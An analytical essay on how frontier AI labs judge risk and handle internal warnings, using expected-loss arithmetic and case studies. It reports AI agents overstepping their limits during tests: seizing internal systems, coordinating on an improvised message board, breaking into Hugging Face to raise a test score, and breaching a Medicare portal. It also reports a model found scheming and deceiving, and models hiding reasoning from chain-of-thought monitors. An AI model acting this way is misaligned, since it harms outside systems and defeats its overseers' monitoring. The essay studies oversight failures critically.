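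Lab leaders may sincerely worry about AI and still put commercial ambition first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but observes that he isn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require rivals to adopt tests that it already runs. The rivals don't seem to object, as Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on outside testing by July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Their agreement makes it less likely that Anthropic alone would benefit, though rules that suit all three companies could still burden newcomers. The share sale is also ambiguous evidence of Amodei's priorities, because a lab that wants to influence the industry by leading it needs enormous sums to keep its lead.

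### Right about capability, less so about control

Lab leaders have mostly been right to expect rapid progress. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei predicted that AI would do all the work of software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Fortune (2026) reported that he also expected half of white-collar jobs to disappear within five years. Hassabis was more cautious. He gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI within the decade, and did not expect it to come from models built exactly like today's.

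The deadline for the prediction about developers is about a month away, and the prediction will probably be wrong if taken literally. AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies, as Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, while four years earlier it could barely write a coherent line. But OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the work researchers delegated, according to Fortune (2026).

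The prediction about science looks much better. An unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and Altman said he hadn't expected this so soon. Amodei told CBS News (2026) that the speed of progress was a warning sign, and CBS titled a clip with his admission that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would move. Some of these forecasts predicted too much progress and others too little, so optimism about capability doesn't explain the pattern.

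There is less reason to trust the labs' hopes for control. Pachocki explains that control might lag behind capability because current methods improve skills that are easy to measure faster than qualities that are hard to measure. A mathematical proof can be checked, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a model will behave well in an unfamiliar situation. A lab that underestimates how fast capability will improve also has less time for safety than it planned. If it expects to need four years to learn how to control a powerful system, and its engineers build the system ahead of schedule in three, it will have the system a year before it expects to be able to control it.

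In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team and set itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. OpenAI conceded that success wasn't guaranteed but said it was optimistic. It would consider the problem solved only when the evidence convinced other experts in machine learning and safety.

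The team meant to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast computing power to multiply its work. AI assistants would help people judge answers too difficult to check alone. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its tests caught the worst of them.

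OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised share of computing power. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips. Most of these sources said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, in which Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, took part. Another source said the shortage existed from the start.

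Nobody had defined the promise precisely either. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The difference is large in a fast-growing company. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, it could have kept its promise by giving safety research 5 per cent of the 2023 amount each year, which would be only about 0.6 per cent of the total by the fourth year.

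The plan predicted that researchers could solve the problem in four years, by July 2027. That prediction looks very likely to fail, since Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that his field had no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and probably wouldn't get one soon without help from stronger AI. But the team never got its chips, so its failure wouldn't show that four years with them would have been too short. The plan also made a prediction about OpenAI's own conduct, that it would keep funding safety research once its products needed the same computers, and this proved wrong within a year.

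Salib considered several explanations for the team's end. OpenAI might have found the danger smaller than it had feared, abandoned safety for profit, or never meant its warnings. He thought the profit explanation most likely, and argued that even an honest change of mind would not excuse closing the team so soon. He gave little weight to the possibility that OpenAI had changed its method. But when Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned, Altman and Brockman replied that safety required "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and Kahn took this as a shift from theories about future models towards tests on current ones. OpenAI has also kept the central idea of an automated researcher that would help with alignment, which Pachocki lists among the company's main goals for 2026.

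Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside models and originally aimed to explain their mechanisms completely. In April 2025 Amodei set a nearer goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. On 3 December 2026 the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. It had found a complete explanation difficult to reach, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text were showing promise. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such methods, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

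Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar retreat that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Two separate teams gave up the same ambition, so the problem was probably that the ambition was too high, not just that one company managed it badly. The retreat is also a reason to think better of both teams, since a team in denial would have kept the old goal. Amodei's goal for 2027 may still be achievable, because a monitor can catch a problem even if no one understands the whole model.

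Labs sometimes beat their own safety deadlines. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the project had a clear criterion for success and many attempts to learn from, both of which Superalignment lacked.

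In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's approach is excellent if safety mainly requires care and good operations, but grimly insufficient if the problem goes well beyond that.

### Four reasons to go ahead

A simple calculation separates the beliefs that could lie behind the same decision. Let B be the benefit that a lab expects from a project, p the probability of disaster and L the loss it counts if disaster happens. The lab goes ahead if

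B > pL

If the benefit is 10, the probability of the loss is 2 per cent and the loss is 1,000, the expected loss (pL) is 20. That is more than the benefit, so the lab should stop. Changing any one of these numbers can reverse the decision.

| Why the lab goes ahead | Calculation | Evidence that would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It underestimates the probability | 10 > 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | Private estimates far below those of outsiders with the same data | Outside estimates, incident reports, structured dissent |
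| It ignores losses that fall on others | 10 > 2% × 300 = 6 | Internal papers that count only fines, lawsuits and lost sales | Liability or compulsory insurance |
| It thinks rivals would cause most of the harm anyway | 10 > 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | It slows down once it is sure that they will | Agreements that outsiders can verify |
| It values the benefit more highly | 50 > 2% × 1,000 = 20 | It would go ahead with no rivals and with full liability | Giving somebody else a say in the decision |

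The wrong remedy can be useless. Another briefing on the danger won't change the mind of a lab that already believes the chance is 2 per cent, and a lab that believes it is 0.5 per cent may accept heavy liability because it expects never to pay. Several small errors can also combine. Suppose a lab puts the probability at 1.5 per cent, counts only 800 of the loss and values the benefit at 13. With any one of these errors alone, it would still stop. With all three, the expected loss, pL, is 12, which is less than the benefit of 13, so it goes ahead.

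The best evidence that lab leaders underestimated the danger is how they reacted to the Hugging Face breach. Altman called it OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, and Amodei said it was one of two things that changed his mind about slowing down. Someone who had fully expected such an incident would have had little reason to change their views. A good risk estimate should also fall about as often as it rises, because it should already account for any predictable trend.

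Still, all these revisions followed the same few months of events, so they provide little more evidence than a single revision would. The danger itself may also have grown. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about misbehaviour from such weak models. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, he could have been correct both to keep going then and to call for a slowdown later.

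It is easier to see how a company might leave out part of the loss, because its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Bloomberg put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026. A disaster that cost the world $3 trillion would cost Anthropic's shareholders at most about a third of that, close to the 300 out of 1,000 in the table. This gives a lab a reason to undercount the loss, but only its internal papers could show whether it does.

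Amodei's case against a pause includes the other three explanations. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first (rivals), expects great benefits (B), and believes it is possible to build AI safely (p). The benefit is personal as well as commercial for him, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His list does not include disregard for other people's losses, but that means little because no lab leader is likely to volunteer it.

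#### Rivals and verified agreements

The appeal to rivals depends on what each lab would do if the others stopped. Imagine two labs that each gain 10 by building. The chance of disaster is zero if neither builds, 1.5 per cent if one does and 2 per cent if both do. If each counts the full loss of 1,000 from a disaster, each does best to copy the other. A lab whose rival is building can expect −10 by building and −15 by holding back. A lab whose rival is holding back can expect −5 by building and 0 by holding back. If they count less of the loss, their behaviour changes.

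| Loss that each lab counts | What each lab does | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | Builds, and likes it better when both build than when neither does | Liability or a legal limit |
| 500 to 667 | Builds whatever its rival does, though both would gain if both stopped | An agreement with penalties |
| 667 to 2,000 | Copies its rival | Proof that the rival has stopped |
| Over 2,000 | Holds back whatever its rival does | Nothing more is needed |

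Only the second row is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the labs' position. Amodei's proposals fit the third row better. He wants independent evaluators working inside every lab, with access like an employee's, so that each company can check what the others are doing. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.

Karpf doubts that evaluators can do the job unless the government requires them and can punish the companies. He points out that banks have supervisors on their premises because the law requires it. He predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He and Amodei disagree partly about how much of the loss the labs count. Trustworthy information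 may be enough if they count nearly all of it, but penalties will also be needed if they count only half.

Anthropic calls its existence "a calculated bet", as quoted by Lawfare, that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. Amodei believes the company can make the total risk lower than if it had never existed, which is a bolder claim than saying its rivals would do the harm anyway. If Anthropic's presence cut the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent, the company would have a reason to build even if it earned nothing, because the reduction alone would be worth 2 in the example.

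He calls the mechanism a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's example lowered the risk by 0.2 points and the extra speed raised it by 0.3, the company's existence would make everyone less safe. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so whether it raises or lowers the risk overall is a matter of judgement, and overplacement would lead the founders of any lab to judge in their own favour. A fair test would record which safety practices rivals copied from Anthropic, and how much sooner they released stronger models because Anthropic had released one.

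#### What researchers say in private

The journalist Jasmine Sun has collected evidence on motives by interviewing researchers at frontier labs off the record, for about an hour each. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she had asked them what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, and that almost all had no idea. They expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, and thought this would be especially hard on young people.

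These researchers accept a harm they foresee, at least in the case of job losses. Sun found several motives for carrying on, which correspond to different parts of the calculation. Some researchers think the technology is coming whatever they do, which is the argument about rivals. Others want to secure their own future before AI creates what they call a "permanent underclass". Securing it raises B for the researcher but doesn't benefit the rest of the public.

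Some researchers are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. They may think cures for terrible diseases are worth a large risk, or they may think the risk is small. A few prominent people Sun met didn't care whether humans stay in charge, or preferred that they didn't. Such a person might agree with the critics about the probability of losing control but not think that would be bad. Sun did not think this view was common in the labs.

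Sun also describes how optimism could spread without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. "Doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley for people who want to slow down, and she thinks it discourages ambitious young people from doing careful work, though the prestige of the scientists who have warned about AI partly protects technical safety research. Sun spoke to friends and acquaintances as well as strangers and gives no counts, so readers can't tell from her interviews how common each motive is. But her subjects had nothing to gain from appearing worried in public, which makes it hard to dismiss the labs' fears as marketing.

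### The argument over iterative deployment

Labs that accept some danger still need a way to keep it small, and OpenAI's has been iterative deployment. Altman argued in 2023 that releasing gradually more powerful systems gives people and institutions time to adapt, whereas a company that worked in secret for years would spring a much larger change on them at once. Defenders of the approach also point out that testers can't think of everything that millions of users will try. Pachocki adds that progress in safety has usually come from work on capability. For example, training models on human feedback was key to building the early AI assistants, and researchers couldn't develop ways to monitor a model's reasoning until they had models that reasoned.

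The argument needs three premises: that a company will notice failures, that they will be small, and that it can repair them.

Failures have become harder to notice. OpenAI's main method for noticing them is to read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In training, the company rewards the result and neither rewards nor penalizes the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning. OpenAI also hid the reasoning from its customers, mainly to avoid later pressure to tidy it up.

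Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing anything down. Lindsey reports that Anthropic found this last ability in its own model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Both companies are working on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, and Pachocki thinks the difficulties may be solvable.

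Weaker monitoring can also look like progress. Suppose models misbehave 20 times a month and the company catches 90 per cent of cases, or 18. If its monitors later catch only 45 per cent, or 9, staff will see the number of incidents halve although the models are no safer. A company that uses its incident count to decide how fast to move will then speed up when its monitoring has become worse.

The second premise, that failures will be small, holds only if each new model is a modest step beyond the last. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and he expects the next few years to bring jumps at least as large as the recent ones. Gradual release also doesn't limit failures that happen before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model and were trying to raise their score on a security test.

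Amodei thinks that breach counts against the premise, even though it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He argues that more capable agents with the same degree of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. Within 6 to 12 months, he says, such a group might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timing is a guess, but his reasoning doesn't depend on it. If the damage was small only because the agents were weak, it gives no reassurance about more capable ones.

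The most plausible premise about the failures labs have seen so far is that labs can repair them. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can also withdraw or retrain a bad model. But a repair may cover only the cases the company trained on. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people while breaking into computers unrelated to their task. Another approach is to teach a model to think in generally decent ways, but according to Pachocki, enough further training on very hard goals can lead such a model to distort its decent-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

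Some damage would also outlast any repair to the model. Retraining can't recall a pathogen or shut down copies of an agent on other people's computers. Robinson's objection to trial and error is strongest for this kind of damage. Pachocki replies that the world will need powerful, well-aligned AI to protect it against other AI, which he considers the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. But the defending model would have to be trustworthy, so a lab would need to solve at least part of the alignment problem before relying on this defence.

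The three premises tend to fail together, because a more capable model is better at hiding, can do more harm, and is harder to stop. Iterative deployment therefore works best for mistakes that are frequent, easy to see and not very harmful, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. For rarer and worse failures, Altman's rule of September 2026 would instead require OpenAI to argue convincingly that a model was safe before training it. Much of the evidence would still have to come from weaker models, so OpenAI would need some reason to believe that the stronger one would behave the same way.

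## How AI labs respond to warnings

Releasing models in steps makes them safer only if the company acts on the problems it finds. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the danger and say so. The warning then has to reach a person with the authority to change the plan, and that person has to act on it.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody at a lab notices a particular danger. If they notice it, there is a 60 per cent chance that they speak up. If they speak up, there is a 70 per cent chance that the warning reaches a decision-maker, and if it does, a 50 per cent chance that the decision-maker acts. The chance that the danger leads to action is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 17 per cent. The lab would fail to act on about five in six such dangers, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

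If the lab raises the chance of speaking up to 0.9, perhaps by protecting people who complain, the total rises to 25 per cent. Increasing the chance of action to 0.9 instead raises the total to 30 per cent, because the weakest link has the most room for improvement. The links also affect one another. People who expect their managers to ignore them often keep quiet, so a manager who visibly acts on warnings will hear more of them. If this also raised the chance of speaking up to 0.75, the total would be 38 per cent.

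Having more employees who could warn of a danger helps less when all their warnings pass through the same manager to the same executive. If one employee has a 48 per cent chance of noticing the danger and speaking up, the chance that at least one of three independent employees does so is 86 per cent. But if their warnings then all succeed or all fail, the chance of action rises only from 17 to 30 per cent, and it could not exceed 35 per cent however many employees could speak up.

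If the critics are right, warnings are likely to fail either at the start, because inexperienced staff don't recognise a sign of danger, or at the end, because optimistic leaders discount what they are told. Whether a warning gets from staff to leaders depends more on how the company is organised and whether people fear for their jobs than on inexperience or optimism.

### Optimists and bad news

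In 2007 Thomas Åstebro, Scott Jeffrey and Gordon Adomdza published a study of inventors who had asked a Canadian organisation to assess their inventions. The assessors advised many of them to give up. This was good advice, since Åstebro had found that only 5 of 411 inventions with the lowest grade reached the market, and none of the five succeeded. Even so, 29 per cent of the inventors told to give up kept spending money on their project, and 51 per cent kept spending time on it.

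Inventors who were more optimistic or had already spent more were more likely to persist. Overconfidence, which the researchers measured separately, made no difference. The study is good evidence that optimism can weaken the last link, though most of the inventors stopped spending money, and those who continued were risking their own. *Failing to Learn from Failure*, a 2020 article in Organization Science, similarly argues that optimism impedes founders' innovation.

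These inventors received a clear verdict, but a warning about a dangerous technology often comes as a near miss, which people can easily take for good news. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed this in experiments published in 2008. Their participants, who included NASA staff, read about a manager who was short of time and had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated before launching an unmanned spacecraft.

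In one version of the story, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a fault, but the mission survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In a third, the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the failure.

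Another experiment asked people whether to drive a Mars rover through a probable dust storm. All the participants read the same estimate of the chance that a storm would disable the rover. Those who also read that it had come through earlier storms unharmed were much more willing to drive on. Surviving a storm is normally some evidence that storms are survivable, but the participants already had the odds. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people who knew about the earlier storms worried less about the same odds.

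Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on how people see the near miss. People became bolder if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. When a lab's agent takes over an internal server and gets no further, the lab's staff can describe the event either way.

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they treat bad news. In a pathological organisation, leaders care most about their own power and punish people who bring bad news. In a bureaucratic one, departments guard their rules and territory and neglect those people. Leaders of a generative organisation care most about the mission, so they train people to bring bad news, and they investigate when something fails.

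Westrum also listed six ways an organisation can respond to a particular sign of trouble. It can suppress the news, isolate whoever brought it, play it down in public, fix only the reported case, fix every similar case, or look for the underlying cause. This list is more useful than the three types for judging AI labs, because a company with thousands of employees can respond in all six ways in the same month.

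### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company launched a model update despite concerns from its own staff. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand had said that this one "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related ones,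 but none of the pre-launch checks measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

The testers noticed something and reported it, and the people deciding on the launch heard the warning but did not act on it. As on the night before the Challenger launch, people with a valid concern could not express it in a form that the decision-makers accepted as proof.

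The user trial deserved less weight than it got, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery, so a good result couldn't rule that fault out. Suppose one update in five has a serious flattery problem, and a trial goes well for 90 per cent of the flattering models and 80 per cent of the sound ones. A good trial then raises the chance of a problem slightly, from 20 to 22 per cent. If the testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the flattering models and 15 per cent of the sound ones, their unease alone raises the chance from 20 to 50 per cent. OpenAI's real figures may be very different.

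Optimism may have contributed, since OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had already released several others for the same model. But misplaced trust in measurements explains the decision at least as well. OpenAI later promised to block launches because of such impressions, even when the measurements looked good.

### The Hugging Face incident

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees e-mailed senior executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no safeguards. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints part of the Times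 story.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman said that the company took every safety report seriously and had special channels for raising concerns, but needed to improve faster. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, made most everyday security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved.

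Further signs came from the tests. OpenAI published the dates on 26 August in its technical report on the incident and in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| When | What people knew | What they did | Where the chain broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees thought that the company monitored its tests too little | Executives told them that the tests had to move quickly | Action |
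| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn what this meant | Reaching a decision-maker |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a test, and found that they were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | Action |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system | They shut the system down, repaired it and let tests resume on 7 July | Action that dealt with only part of the problem |

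The attack began the day after the tests resumed, and the worst of it came between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruders were its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

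Two groups at OpenAI, including the responders of 27 June, had seen the message board before July, but the leaders who handled the shutdown on 5 July didn't know about it or understand its importance. More caution would not have helped those leaders act on something nobody had explained to them. Inexperience is a plausible cause, because an organisation used to running dangerous operations would normally require each shift to pass such findings on to the next. A similar failure to pass on information preceded the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

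The shutdown also resembles the near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments. Agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research system, and the company contained them without harm to outsiders. Staff repaired the weaknesses they found and restarted the tests within two days. In Westrum's terms, they fixed the immediate problem. They might have waited longer if they had asked why agents in a test were attacking the company's systems and what the same agents would try next.

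The two employees turned out to be roughly right about the monitoring they had asked for. OpenAI already had early chain-of-thought monitors, but it was not running them on these tests. It later calculated that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That overstates what the company could have achieved at the time, because it had since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

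The executives' reply doesn't show whether they thought the tests were safe, or thought them dangerous but feared losing ground to competitors. They responded to a question about danger by citing a deadline and, as far as the published account shows, did not argue that the employees were wrong about the monitoring. This fits commercial pressure better than optimism, although optimism would also make a tight deadline easier to defend.

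OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. It wrote in its summary that weaknesses in how it responded to early signs and escalated them had contributed to the incident, and that, with hindsight, some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, it wrote only that they "could have". OpenAI's account is the main public source for what its staff saw in May and June, since the outside review covered only 7 to 13 July.

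Most of OpenAI's new rules address the steps that failed. Automatic alerts now go straight to researchers and security engineers, and OpenAI is clarifying who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

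The two e-mails were part of a wider set of complaints. Reuters interviewed five people familiar with OpenAI's security for *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). According to the report, staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, including to top leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They worried most that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could read technical details of many unrelated projects.

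OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. According to one of these people, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. It could therefore find the staff for this work, but seems to have done so only after a widely publicized incident.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a programme manager at OpenAI, gave one of the earlier warnings. After a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023, he wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him the following spring. Fortune (2024) reported that the company denied any connection to the memo, and that another outlet had attributed the dismissal to an alleged leak. If the memo did play a part, OpenAI behaved like Westrum's pathological organisation. Even if it didn't, other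 employees may have concluded that it did and kept their own worries to themselves.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw personal information or patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the Australian government gave to parliament.

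OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the breach. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing old training and test runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later, by emailing an inbox where the public reports security flaws.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had meant to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation. The company now thinks it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). In October the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, where he was contrite and described new measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry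 on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

In this case, OpenAI had a warning to give and was slow to give it. During those 29 days, the agency that ran the portal did not know about the flaw and could not repair it, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Researchers naturally tend to wait for a complete account because they don't like to publish partial results. To avoid such delays, industries that handle dangerous materials usually require a short notice immediately and a full report later.

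The warning then moved slowly through the Australian government. Services Australia, the agency responsible, checked the inbox once a day and found the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the e-mail. A public agency with no AI founder and no shares to sell was evidently slow in the same way, so OpenAI's culture may not explain all of its delay.

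But OpenAI had also kept quiet about another incident, in which its agents misused a German wiki, until Reuters published a story about it. Its officials had known about the incident for weeks while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. After the story appeared, OpenAI said that it needed to expand its practices for disclosing such incidents and that the industry had no clear standard.

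Fortune (2026) noted on 7 September that no American law obliged OpenAI to disclose such incidents. By then the company had promised to publish a framework for reporting them. The Medicare breach had been in its records for almost four weeks, and Australia still did not know. The promise makes it harder to blame the delay on ignorance of what outsiders would want to know. An overworked legal department or fear of more bad publicity would explain the delay better than optimism about the danger, because the breach had already happened and nobody needed to estimate its likelihood.

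### Warnings at Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before its release found that it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving, and that one wrote "please do not launch" in an internal discussion. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team reviewing such risks, overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra protections.

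If her account is right, the warning reached the people in charge and they knowingly accepted the risk. Google was then 25 years old and had long-established review procedures, and its founders no longer ran it. Competition with ChatGPT therefore explains the decision better than a founder's optimism does.

Meta employees warned that the company's chatbots could engage in sexual role-play and that the company was not protecting under-age users, The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025. Meta called the newspaper's tests of the chatbots artificial, but tightened its restrictions.

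xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received its clearest warning from consumer groups. In August 2025 they asked American regulators to investigate xAI's image generator, because people could use it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Around the end of that year, users did so on a huge scale. xAI restricted the tool in January 2026, after several governments objected. The groups had identified the harm more than four months in advance, and they needed no special knowledge of AI to do so.

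Anthropic has reported a case in which it heeded a warning. In 2025 it asked Apollo Research, an independent organisation, to test an early version of the model Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company, because it found that the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic did not release it. The company kept training the model and launched a later version in May, after concluding from its own tests that it had largely dealt with the problem.

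After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. 杨 also names Google, and writes that the companies did not know at the time what their models were doing. In those cases, it seems that no one noticed the problem in time to warn about it. No published account describes an employee at these companies who foresaw the problem and was rebuffed, but reporters have examined OpenAI far more closely than its rivals.

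### Hits, false alarms and hindsight

Almost all of these cases became public because something went wrong. A lab rarely attracts attention by heeding a warning and preventing an accident, or by ignoring a warning that was mistaken. Journalists who work backwards from accidents will therefore find ignored warnings even at a lab that heeds most valid ones.

Three hypothetical labs each receive 200 warnings a year. At each lab, ten warnings are real, meaning an accident will follow unless the lab acts, and the other 190 are mistaken. Acting on a real warning is a hit, and acting on a mistaken one is a false alarm.

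| Lab | Hits | Real warnings ignored | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 of 10 | 4 | 19 of 190 |
| Optimistic | 3 of 10 | 7 | 4 of 190 |
| Inexperienced | 3 of 10 | 7 | 19 of 190 |

Every accident at all three labs follows an ignored warning, so finding such a warning doesn't show which kind of lab had the accident. Even at the careful lab, reporters will find four stories a year about employees whom nobody listened to. To tell the careful lab from the other two, reporters would have to know how many warnings it heeded.

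The optimistic and inexperienced labs have the same number of accidents, but for different reasons. In terms of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, the optimistic lab is as good as the careful one at telling real warnings from mistaken ones, but it demands stronger evidence before it acts. The inexperienced lab is worse at telling them apart, and it stops work almost five times as often as the optimistic lab when nothing is wrong. A rule to stop when in doubt would help the optimistic lab a great deal, but it would mostly give the inexperienced lab more false alarms. The inexperienced lab needs people, monitors and methods that can recognise a real danger.

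Records of false alarms would therefore help to show whether a lab's main problem is optimism or inexperience. No lab has published such records, so outsiders don't know, for instance, how often OpenAI's on-call staff normally receive alerts like the one on 27 June. Letting the test run on was careless if they receive one a month, but easier to understand if they receive fifty a day, in which case the fault lies with whoever designed the alerts.

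False alarms also waste money and time, but pausing for them can still be worthwhile. Suppose OpenAI's new rule leads to 50 pauses in a month, each pause takes two hours of work, and one of the 50 alerts is real. The lab loses 100 hours to catch one real danger. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold more than a month later. If an incident on that scale delays work by 30 days, or 720 hours, the pauses save time overall as long as at least one real alert in seven would otherwise lead to such an incident. This estimate counts only the lab's lost time, not the harm to anyone else.

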